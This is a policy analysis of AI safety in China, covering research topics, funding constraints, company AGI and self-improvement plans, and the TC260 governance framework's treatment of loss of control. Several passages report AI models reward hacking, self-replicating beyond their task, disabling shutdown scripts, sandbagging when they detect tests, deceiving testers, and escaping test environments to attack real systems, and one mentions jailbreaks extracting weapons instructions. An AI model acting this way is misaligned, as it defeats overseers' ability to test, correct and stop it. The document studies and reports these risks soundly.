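Chinese safety research topics have changed as AI has developed. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, has highlighted recent papers on AI models for proteins and on agents that copy themselves. Later issues added agent security, the use of AI in science, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. TC260, the standards committee, has published a 90-page report on the risks of agents, so the interest extends beyond universities.

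Researchers at Chinese companies work on reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. In a 2016 OpenAI experiment, an agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. Alibaba's Qwen team, in a June 2026 paper, called such behaviour "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that Chinese technical papers describe agents exploiting network access and crashing internal systems. None of the papers reports an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment.

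The Qwen team's conclusion matters for the wider debate because it concerns systems that companies already sell. If imperfect goals always produce some reward hacking, developers can't fix the problem once and will have to keep containing it in stronger models. The paper doesn't show that reward hacking will lead models to try to seize power.

### Does loss of control require AGI?

Chinese researchers disagree about how much of this work concerns present risks. Zhou Bowen and Shao Jing, who co-wrote the 2026 Shanghai report, study deception and self-replication in existing models. They consider current risks manageable but want continuous monitoring, because new weaknesses keep appearing. Zeng Yi, who told Senator Sanders that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence safe, is more pessimistic about the long term.

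Other scientists doubt that today's methods will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, made this case with Ma Yuxi and Zhang Chi in *Brain in a Vat* (2023). They argue that common tests overstate the abilities of language models. In their view, a generally intelligent agent sets new tasks for itself, has values that guide its choices, and understands the world by acting in it. They argue that a model that learns passively from text lacks this link between knowledge and action.

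Zhou Zhihua, a computer scientist at Nanjing University, was sceptical for a different reason. In a 2018 essay on "strong AI", meaning machines with minds of their own, he wrote that mainstream research had never aimed to build such machines and that existing techniques would not automatically produce them. He added that scientists should not try to build them even if they could. On that point he agreed with people who now want to ban superintelligence.

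Both texts predate the agents in the Shanghai experiments. Those agents run commands, observe the results and try again, which weakens the claim that language models only absorb text. But they act inside computers, and Zhu's group was concerned with the physical world, so his central objection remains unsettled.

A third group accepts that AGI could be dangerous but puts present harms first. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China. Ranking risks this way is reasonable if their likelihood changes slowly, but less so if AI speeds up its own development, because a government could then have little time to raise the priority.

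Much of the dispute depends on whether AGI is the only kind of AI that people could lose control of. A system could fall short of Zhu's demanding definition of AGI and still cause serious trouble. An agent doesn't need values of its own to start too many copies of a program, or to hide a failure because hiding it earns a better score. Zhu could therefore be right about AGI while the Shanghai researchers are right to study control now.

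The sceptics have a stronger case against the later chapters of *AI 2027*. Nothing in the self-replication tests comes close to Agent-4's long-term scheming, since the agents had a short task and often misunderstood their own situation. One version of Claude set up a working replacement service, then noticed that the old one was still shrinking and created a second replacement by mistake.

### Money and careers

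ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argued in October 2026 that the main obstacle to AI safety in China is a lack of resources. Its author met talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full-time, but the only openings were poorly funded doctoral places and a handful of posts.

China's 539 billionaires could easily pay for more AI safety work. Together they own $2.2 trillion, about a quarter of what American billionaires own. But Chinese charities received only $21 billion in donations in 2023, less than 4% of the $557 billion donated in the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, while independent work in China "has basically no money".

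Two laws from 2016 help explain this. The Charity Law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and it places charitable work under Communist Party leadership. The Overseas NGO Law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public security authorities. In the following years, many Chinese non-profits went from getting 80 to 90% of their money from abroad to getting the same share at home. A wealthy American donor therefore can't simply create a Chinese counterpart to the research groups in San Francisco or London.

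The source of domestic donations also matters, because companies that depend on official goodwill have little reason to be the first to fund research on human extinction. Companies gave 77% of Chinese donations in 2023, whereas individuals gave 67% of American donations. Most of the money in China goes to established causes such as health and education.

But the laws don't explain everything. About 10% of Chinese donations in 2023, roughly $2 billion, went to scientific research. One per cent of the research money would be about $20 million a year, enough to pay for many AI safety researchers at universities, and donors wouldn't need to found an independent organisation first. Donors haven't given this money, which suggests that few of them know or care about AI safety, or that they doubt officials would welcome the gift.

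The state fills part of the gap. ChinaTalk names the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT and TC260 as the largest institutions in the field, but safety is not the main focus of any of them. The Shanghai laboratory comes closest, with a dedicated safety programme and a platform called Shu'an (书安), released in 2026. CnAISDA, the network that represents China abroad, adds few jobs because its members already work elsewhere.

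Firms can also earn money by selling safety services, which lets them employ people without donations. More than 6,000 companies have completed the official filing for a public AI product. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes vendors who help with the paperwork and larger firms that sell safety as a service. Their customers mostly need to pass the required tests, so a firm that spent its time on the risk of deceptive superintelligence would struggle to find buyers.

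### The case for ideology

The competing explanation is that the Party's beliefs hold back research. China Media Project argues that the Party's long-term plans to use AI as a source of national strength seriously constrain companies and scientists. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China offers a narrower version in the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. She thinks China takes the risks seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

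The growth in papers counts against the idea that ideology suppresses safety research itself. State-backed laboratories publish on deception, self-replication and loss of control under their own names. Schaefer's version of the idea fits this record better, because scientists can study these dangers without concluding that China should slow down.

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Tencent, and found published safety results for only 31 of them. Only nine models had results published at or before launch. The large companies can afford the tests and may run them privately, so lack of money is a poor explanation for how little they publish. Secrecy towards competitors could explain the gap as well as politics could. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies.

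The two explanations are also harder to separate than ChinaTalk suggests. Independent groups lack money partly because the Party distrusts organisations it does not control, whatever they work on. Officials who were fully convinced that AI is dangerous could still restrict these groups. More concern in Beijing would then lead to more state research, but not necessarily more independent research.

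ChinaTalk points out that a young American can join a small non-profit and spend years on a question that neither Washington nor a leading AI company considers important. A Chinese researcher with an equally unpopular idea usually has to persuade a university or a state-backed laboratory first. If these institutions follow CAICT's ranking, researchers will find support more easily for work on present harms than for work on AGI, even if the sceptics turn out to be wrong.

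## What Chinese AI companies say about AGI, self-improvement and safety

Chinese AI companies have far more money than the country's independent safety researchers, and several of their leaders say they want to use it to build AGI. *AI 2027* and many other Western forecasts assume that China will recognise a race to superintelligence and join it. The companies' statements support part of this assumption, but the state's targets and the distribution of chips in 2026 fit it less well.

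### AGI as a company goal

Most of the statements in this table are quoted in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 about whether China is racing towards AGI. The Tencent statement comes from a June 2026 company event covered in NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push*.

| Company | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, founder | "Our destination is AGI." |
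| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin, chief executive | AGI is "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years" |
| Alibaba | Eddie Wu, chief executive | "Alibaba's ultimate goal is to achieve AGI." |
| Zhipu AI | Tang Jie, founder | AGI research "around superintelligence and superalignment" |
| Tencent | Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist | "in China we should establish a long-term AGI organisation" |
| Baidu | Robin Li, chief executive | "today's most powerful AI is far from AGI" |

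The speakers don't all mean the same thing by AGI. Wu wants AI that can do more than 80% of what people can do, and expects it to create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of global output. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found a similarly practical view across Chinese laboratories, which define AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Only Tang mentions superintelligence in the table, but Wu told Alibaba's Apsara conference in September 2025 that AGI was only the beginning and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

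Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent in 2025, wants AGI for the reasons a product company would. At the June event he said that AI researchers now have a "universal hammer" and that finding good problems for it has become the harder part, according to the transcript in Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey*. Tencent's many products attracted him for that reason. Someone who expected an intelligence explosion soon would be unlikely to stress this point, although the conference was about business uses of AI, which may explain his emphasis.

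Liang has gone furthest in putting AGI before profit. In May 2026, while DeepSeek was raising about $10 billion, he told investors that open-source AGI research would come before commercial products, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026). In purported minutes of a four-hour investor meeting, leaked in July, Liang calls AGI the "main quest" and admits that he doesn't yet know how to reach it, as ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* recounts. He wants models that keep acquiring knowledge on their own, whereas today's models depend on data that people select and label. He expects that once AI research runs on "self-iteration", the resulting systems will solve robotics as well.

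The minutes may not be genuine. Bloomberg had not verified them, though its report, carried by Fortune (2026), attributed a pause in DeepSeek's next funding round partly to Liang's frustration over the online posts. Forged minutes could also have frustrated him, so the report from May, which predates the leak, is better evidence of his priorities. ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours, but this is weak evidence of indifference because a founder asking for money has little reason to dwell on them.

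### Plans for AI that improves itself

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, has committed most explicitly to self-improving AI. In July 2026 Tang wrote to employees that the company would start a "Touch High" plan, which puts AGI research ahead of short-term sales. TechNode (2026) lists the plan's four priorities as long-horizon tasks, autonomous agents, "fully self-training" and "extreme safety governance".

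On 13 September Zhipu announced that about 60% of the net proceeds from a $5 billion fundraising round would go to its next models and its "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. That is up to $3 billion, but it includes ordinary model development, so the amount for self-training is unclear.

In the same month, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which divides recursive self-improvement into five stages. At the first stage, an AI follows improvement procedures designed by engineers. It then begins to choose how to upgrade itself, and later decides what new information or experience it needs. At the last stage, it keeps refining its methods of improvement. The improvement must last and pass to successor systems, so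 a chatbot that corrects one of its answers doesn't qualify.

The paper gives no timetable. It describes the path as relatively clear in software engineering and much harder in robotics and scientific discovery. As Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* explains, it also includes the caveat that self-improvement would be pointless if building and testing each new model cost more than the gains were worth. Peter Bentley of University College London told the site that the idea of AIs generating ever better AIs by themselves is "nonsense", because they would also have to improve their hardware and test themselves in the real world. His objection applies mainly to the last stage. At the earlier stages, a company could save a lot of work while people still supplied the chips and checked the results.

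The last stage would also come close to crossing the first of the Beijing red lines, which ByteDance's head of research signed. The new paper calls for verified testing environments to ensure updates are safe and beneficial before deployment. Such testing would satisfy the red line only if people still approved the updates and helped make them.

Other Chinese developers do similar work without using the term "recursive self-improvement" (递归自我改进), so a search of their announcements for it would miss them. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* gives two examples. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, feeds records of its agents' work back into training and calls this a "self-evolving closed loop" (自进化闭环). It claimed in September 2025 that the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, an AI company that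 its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Both figures are self-reported, and people may still choose the experiments at a company where AI writes most of the code.

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, writes kernels, the small programs that run a model's calculations efficiently on chips. In a blog post of 13 September, translated in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, he says he expects AI to match or surpass him at this within six months or a year. To stay employed, he thinks he will have to become a "mecha pilot" (机甲驾驶员) who directs agents. He keeps working on the models that will replace him because other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders reason in much the same way when they hesitate to stop using Agent-4.

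Liu thinks society may end up either communist or like *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game set in a world dominated by corporations. He cuts short his description of communism, saying the post might not get past the censors otherwise, which is a rare open admission of self-censorship. His main fear is that Anthropic will control the most advanced AI, and he sees cheap, open models as the remedy. In these passages, his pessimism is about who will control AI rather than whether anyone can. Several Chinese outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, covered the post sympathetically.

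### Whether China is racing towards AGI

ChinaTalk's 2025 debate set a "Believer" against a "Skeptic" on whether China is "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AI will surpass people in nearly every field within years and that this justifies huge investments. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case. The debate covered only what China intends, not whether it could succeed.

Much of the Skeptic's case concerned money and chips. The industry ministry had included AGI in a funding round, but the projects aimed for data centres with only 1,024 AI chips, and the same round covered the metaverse. Alibaba's record investment plan came to about $17.5 billion a year, less than a quarter of what Amazon spent in 2024. The Believer answered that American export controls kept Chinese companies from building larger clusters. The Skeptic replied that China had added more than a million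 AI chips in 2024 alone but had scattered them across small data centres, many of them partly idle, which suggested that the companies lacked conviction more than hardware.

ChinaTalk also said it would change its verdict if the government or major investors changed their tone and resources were radically centralised. The tone has changed somewhat. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for exploring "pathways toward the development of" AGI (通用人工智能) and lists general-purpose large models (通用大模型) separately. This makes the harmless translation of 通用人工智能 as "general-purpose AI" harder to defend than it was in 2023. Qian still calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", partly because the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI.

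Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that Beijing is much more intent on AGI. It says Beijing pursues adoption and frontier research together, so talk of practical uses doesn't show indifference to AGI. Its evidence includes local AGI programmes since 2020 and Xi's call in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. But Xi was speaking about AI in general, and the Skeptic had pointed out that local programmes emphasised uses such as healthcare and urban management. The argument shows that promoting adoption is compatible with racing for AGI, but not that Beijing has joined the race.

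Scarce computing power may also explain China's calm. Chan (2026) argues in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies work on recursive self-improvement too, but believe a takeoff is far off because they have fewer chips and progress more slowly. Policymakers seem to share this view, so they would see little reason to slow down for a crisis they don't expect soon.

A *Wall Street Journal* article from the same month, carried by the Indian newspaper Mint, reports a similar view among some engineers inside the laboratories, who said that they trail American companies by months or more and that an existential threat looks distant. In the article's words, the apocalypse feels to them like "a first-world problem".

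A shortage of chips can explain this attitude, because an AI that does research needs computing power for its experiments. A lag alone cannot, because if American laboratories were close to a takeoff, a Chinese laboratory six months behind would expect to get there about six months later. If Chan is right, Chinese companies should become more worried once they have more chips. Qian suggested to the *Wall Street Journal* that the lag could matter in another way, because people at American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour in their more advanced models.

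She also gives a reason why scientists might expect AGI without an intelligence explosion. Like Zhu Songchun, many in China believe a machine must act in the physical world to become truly intelligent. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, describes an AI with "hands and feet" that predicts what will happen, acts, and learns from the result. Robots cannot repeat this cycle nearly as fast as software can rewrite itself. The theory also suits a country with many factories and too few advanced chips, and Qian thinks belief in it has probably grown along with its convenience. Liang is a prominent exception. In the leaked minutes, he calls world models, which simulate how the world responds to an action, "irrelevant" to higher intelligence.

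Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American think tank, thinks Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, and considers himself an outlier for this view. In an interview with Thompson in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), he cited the stated goals of DeepSeek and Moonshot, and earnings calls in which other laboratories talk about unleashing self-improvement. This talk may be partly advertising, since earnings calls are for investors, but it is harder to dismiss because Zhipu has also allocated money to self-improvement.

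In November 2026 Jacques Thibodeau proposed a label between these readings, "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". It suggests people who expect AI to do human work but don't expect it to go far beyond human ability. The label fits the definition that Asia Society heard in Shanghai. It fits the companies less well, because Alibaba's Wu aims for superintelligence, Zhipu's Tang has named it as a research subject and DeepSeek's Liang wants to find the upper limits of machine intelligence.

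Thompson quotes Qian's essay at length, and the *Wall Street Journal* quotes her too, so the three readings are not fully independent and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology and defence companies have used the supposed race to argue for looser regulation and military contracts. These companies could profit from the story whether or not it is true, which is a reason to check it against Chinese spending and policy.

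### What the "AI+" targets measure

The best-known targets in the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 are for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. China could meet both targets with existing models, and a secret superintelligence project would not help it do so. The targets therefore show that Beijing wants AI used throughout the economy within a few years, but they do not specify how capable the best model should be.

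Beijing has practical reasons for this priority. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer writes that wide use of AI could ease problems including a property crisis, an ageing population and weak consumer confidence. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Xi sees AI as helping a huge number of industries, while Americans ask of every new development whether AGI is close. In *China's AI Strategy*, the political economist Di compares the American approach to a quest for divine enlightenment and prefers China's search for tangible returns.

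China still lags well behind the United States in cloud use, with a rate of about 28% compared with roughly 60%, according to CAICT figures in DigiChina's *Forum* on the Five-Year Plan. Singer warns that rapid AI adoption could eliminate jobs for graduates faster than the state can respond, and the AI+ plan itself calls for assessments of the risks to employment.

The plan can also fund more ambitious research than its targets suggest, so the targets are better evidence of what the leadership wants to measure than of how every laboratory spends the money. Qian found that state-backed laboratories interpret AI+ creatively to justify work on AGI. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, for instance, presented its self-improving system as a contribution to the adoption targets.

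### The "awakening" of mid-2026

*AI 2027* predicts China's awakening in mid-2026, which falls within the better-grounded part of its forecast. The table compares the main elements of this prediction with what happened in 2026.

| *AI 2027* | Events in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The General Secretary commits himself to the AI race | Xi gives his biggest speech on AI so far in July and endorses open source |
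| The state nationalises AI research | Companies go on competing, but DeepSeek becomes partly state-owned |
| New chips go to one giant data centre | The Five-Year Plan gives Beijing more say over where data centres are built, in order to prevent waste |
| A collective led by DeepCent soon uses almost half of China's AI computing power | Huawei reportedly allocates fewer chips to DeepSeek than to larger internet companies |

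The closest match is Beijing's reaction to Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds security flaws in software. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Beijing responded with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match the technology, and Zhipu claimed in August that it had done so. An American breakthrough did make the government act, but the government put pressure on competing companies rather than merging them.

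Public evidence weighs against nationalisation. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, discussing Xi's speech in July, included full nationalisation as one of three scenarios for the future of Chinese AI governance. A state fund's investment in DeepSeek gives officials some influence over the company, but Alibaba and Tencent were due to take part in the same funding round. A secret project is conceivable, but one that took almost half of the country's AI computing power would be difficult to hide because the companies would have to do without those chips.

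According to the leaked minutes, Liang said that Huawei had allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, and that larger companies needed them more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If the minutes are genuine, then contrary to the scenario, the state had not concentrated Huawei's chips at China's most AGI-minded company by then. But they would support the scenario's assumption that Chinese developers get around American export controls.

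The Chinese state has mostly not awakened to AI in the way AI 2027 predicted. But the scenario's central argument depends only on there being a close competitor. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told the *South China Morning Post* in September that American companies still appeared several months ahead, which is close to the gap in the scenario. There could therefore be pressure not to pause even if Beijing cares mainly about adoption and only the companies are racing.

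### Safety commitments and disclosures

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to define thresholds for intolerable risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. More Chinese companies signed the domestic pledge of December 2024.

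Tang's July 2026 letter went beyond the domestic pledge by saying that Zhipu would spend billions of dollars to understand how AI makes decisions, as part of "extreme safety governance", according to the *Wall Street Journal*. That would be an extraordinary sum for interpretability research, and it is hard to reconcile with the September fundraising round, which leaves at most about $2 billion for everything besides new models and self-training. Zhipu would need to find money from elsewhere or count interpretability as model development.

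DeepSeek says that it assesses safety and runs red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, throughout the development of its models. Its guidance for agents recommends limited permissions and human approval for significant operations, according to an overview by Mint. Press reports in 2025 said that the company also ran internal evaluations for frontier risks, but it did not publish the results. Such tests may improve a model, but outsiders cannot use them to learn what it can do. SemiAnalysis' review of Chinese developers suggests that DeepSeek's reticence is normal.

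Chorzempa's interview suggests that Chinese companies give safety low priority partly because they see themselves as followers and think they can reuse American work on alignment and security. They can copy published methods, but they still have to apply and test them on their own models. Moonshot had to review its Kimi models in September 2026 after researchers got them to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons.

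Tencent disclosed more when it released its Hy4 model in November 2026. It said it had removed data on exploiting software flaws from the training material, and that the model's biological abilities were well below the threshold Tencent itself had set for high risk. Days later, Yao Shunyu told a conference in Hong Kong that AI's cyber abilities, and soon its biological ones, would reach the point where real harm is possible. He wanted every company that releases open models to take this seriously, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo*, a Vietnamese news report. Both Yao's warning and Tencent's filtering concern people who misuse AI.

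## How official documents treat loss of human control

The AI Safety Governance Framework, China's main guidance document on AI risk, has covered loss of control as well as misuse since its first version. The standards committee TC260 published it in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. The first version describes AI taking control from people as a future possibility. The third version, released on 14 September 2026, cites reports of models that have already refused to shut down.

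### Three versions of the framework

TC260 wrote version 1.0 of the framework to put Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. Version 2.0 sorted the risks more finely and introduced principles for grading them, SESEC reported a year later. TC260 developed version 3.0 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), with companies and research institutes that included the CAC's own data and technology centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

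The table condenses what each version has on loss of control and on emergency intervention.

| Version | Loss of control | Emergency intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | AI might in future acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with people for control | Emergency controls for AI in government, critical infrastructure and public safety |
| 2.0 (2025) | The same might follow a sudden, unexpected leap in AI's intelligence | Ways for people to step in quickly in extreme situations |
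| 3.0 (2026) | AI already shows signs of improving itself recursively, and might develop faster than people can foresee and control | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response |

The first two versions of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* describe an AI that becomes self-aware and seeks power. The preface to version 3.0 (2026) focuses instead on models and algorithms that increasingly optimise themselves. It says that whether the speed and direction of progress will escape human control "requires attention and vigilance". This is close to the intelligence explosion in Western forecasts, although the preface gives no date and doesn't use the term.

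The wording gives little reason to think the idea came from a Western essay. TC260 uses 自我递归提升 for recursive self-improvement rather than the usual translation, 递归自我改进, and Gao Wen had described the same process in China in 2021. Sheehan's test is to look for a distinctive term and a route by which it travelled, and by that test the passage could have come from almost any source.

Version 3.0 also has a general principle on "preventing loss of control", which singles out agents and repeats that AI must always remain under human control. Another principle calls for timely action against risks to human survival. But TC260 introduces these principles by calling innovation and development "the first priority" (第一要务), so a developer can cite the same two pages to justify either moving fast or stopping.

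### Deception and agents

TC260 lists "behaviour that deviates from expectations" alongside invented facts as a defect of AI models. To complete a task, a model may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation or bypass its safeguards. It may also deceive testers, hide what it can do, or refuse a user's commands. None of this requires self-awareness or AGI. The committee still places a complete escape from human control in a separate class of wider social risks, treating it as a possibility rather than a present problem like these defects.

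A text box gives three examples from "industry reports". Some models kept working after users told them to stop, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse or concealed their actions. A third group broke out of their test environment and attacked real systems to get a better score.

That last example closely resembles the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, though TC260 names no company. If the drafters had that attack in mind, foreign incidents have influenced Chinese guidance more visibly than any foreign forecast has. Chinese developers face the problem too. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the Hong Kong newspaper *The Standard*.

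Models that hide their abilities are a particular problem for a system that relies on tests. According to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to write the framework, told state television that companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators check samples. These three layers protect against a careless or dishonest company better than one would, but they help much less if the model recognises all three as tests. TC260 concedes that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations.

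Agents get a category of their own in version 3.0. TC260 divides their risks into four kinds:

- misuse of identities and permissions;
- faulty planning, including goals that an attacker has hijacked;
- compromised tools;
- false or stolen memories.

It adds that an agent with a legitimate goal may form the intention to carry out a cyberattack on its own.

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster China Central Television that models have moved since late 2025 from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so their online actions can now have effects in the physical world (*人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

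An appendix covers managing agents. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person must approve its riskiest actions. When an agent retires, the operator revokes its credentials and cleans up any processes it left running. In a commentary on the framework, the South Korean news site OhmyNews compares this to personnel management. The comparison also shows a weakness, because a copy of an agent without a registered identity has no credentials to revoke, just as an employer can't dismiss someone it doesn't know about. In the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, some agents started far more copies than their task allowed.

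Some of the ideas in Version 3.0 had already appeared in a policy that the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued in May 2026. It names "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour, according to *The Standard*. Users are to keep the final say over decisions. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, had also called on 1 September for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape from test environments and attack outside systems.

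### Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

Version 1.0 warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Version 2.0 explained that models learn the basic science from their training data and can look up more, so extremists might obtain knowledge that existing controls keep from them. It calls this a loss of control (失控) over knowledge of weapons, so a search for the Chinese term will also find passages that are not about humans losing control of AI.

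Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in version 2.0 about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. In version 3.0, TC260 points out that users can remove the safeguards of open models and that nobody can fix every copy, but also that outsiders can hardly check the safeguards of closed models. That balance suits a country whose companies publish many of their best models. OhmyNews finds that version 3.0 covers all the catastrophic dangers discussed in the United States, along with many that American documents leave out, such as harm to cultural diversity.

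The State Council's November 2025 white paper on arms control, a higher-ranking document, is more selective. It describes the dangers of combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses as "increasingly prominent". Its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues don't mention dangers from AI, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The newsletter suggests that the white paper singled out chemicals because China had just hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the international chemical weapons watchdog and wanted to advertise it. Other Chinese government bodies have raised the biological and nuclear dangers.

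### Legal force

The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. Wen told China Central Television that regulators can still use it as a yardstick for companies. He also expects companies that follow it to win more trust from customers. A Chinese company that needs the CAC's goodwill to launch its products will probably take the framework seriously, but outsiders cannot see how regulators apply it to loss of control.

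OhmyNews describes how the guidance could become binding. National standards would adopt parts of the framework, detailed rules for each industry would follow, and companies would apply those rules according to the level of risk. The most direct route would be the mandatory standard for agents that China has begun to draft.

For now, much depends on developers. Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI governance at Wen's university, told the Simon Institute in an interview that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular tests by people who try to provoke harmful behaviour. In a passage quoted by ChinAI, Zhang said the rules mainly rely on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre told 央广网 that China still lacks routine professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors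 and the strength of safeguards. Without such tests, regulators are unlikely to catch a model that pretends to be safe.

### CAICT's low ranking

CAICT ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority in a 58-page safety report of November 2025. It sets priorities by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. The table shows its main categories, as summarised by AI Safety in China.

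| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harms that current systems already cause | High | High | Already in use | High |
| Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| AGI that becomes self-aware and escapes control | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium-low |

Two low scores thus outweigh a very high one, which is a problem when harms differ enormously in size. In an invented example, a data leak is certain to happen within five years and will cost 100 million yuan, while a loss-of-control disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in that period and would cost 10 trillion yuan. The disaster's expected cost, its probability multiplied by its harm, is 10 billion yuan, a hundred times the leak's. The leak would deserve the higher rank only if the chance of the disaster were below 1 in 100,000.

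CAICT's method also largely counts AGI's immaturity twice. Immaturity lowers AGI's rank directly, and lowers it again by making AGI less likely to cause harm soon.

The ranking is defensible, though, because a priority can reflect what regulators should work on now rather than what they should fear most. They can test chatbots for leaks today, but they cannot test an AGI that nobody has built, and safeguards designed too early might not fit it. CAICT still asks for long-term monitoring of the danger and technical preparation for it.

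Whether that is enough depends on how much warning people get. If a government needs three years to write and enforce a standard, and the signs of danger become clear only a year before the disaster, it has to start two years before the evidence is clear. Nobody can learn from the first mistake if it is irreversible. The best early measures for such a danger are those that impose little burden until they are needed.

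Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a law letting the State Council suspend the development or use of a dangerous AI technology, with strict conditions to prevent abuse, according to AI Safety in China. Zhou cites warnings by leading AI scientists that misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival. His measure fits CAICT's view of how likely loss of control is, since the power imposes almost no burden until it is used. It would still depend on officials recognising the emergency in time.

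The ranking also depends on CAICT grouping self-aware AGI with refusal to shut down. Self-aware AGI may be far off, but refusal to shut down is not, if the reports cited in version 3.0 are accurate. Ranked separately, refusal would score higher on both likelihood and maturity. CAICT and TC260 also treat advanced technology in nearly opposite ways. TC260 grades risks by a system's intelligence, the scale of its use and the setting, so a more capable system presumably gets a higher grade before it has harmed anyone.

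Much of CAICT's testing focuses on current risks. It tested 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and found that people without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. It rated nine models medium risk and two high risk. But its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, also covered more speculative dangers, with questions about AI's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. That report, whose four authors include people from the industry and public security ministries, also lists failures of value alignment among "unknown risks".

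### The minister's six risks

State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an essay on AI on 13 September 2026, the day before version 3.0 appeared. The table lists his six risks in the order he gave them, based on the long extracts in the financial site JRJ's *人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) and in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*.

| Risk | Chen's examples |
|---|---|
| 1. Political security | Hostile forces spread rumours with deepfakes and bots |
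| 2. Cyberattacks | Models such as Anthropic's Mythos find security flaws on an industrial scale |
| 3. Espionage and leaks | Foreign spies mine data, and Chinese users feed secrets to foreign AI |
| 4. Technological monopoly | Countries with a lead use export controls and closed models to hold others back |
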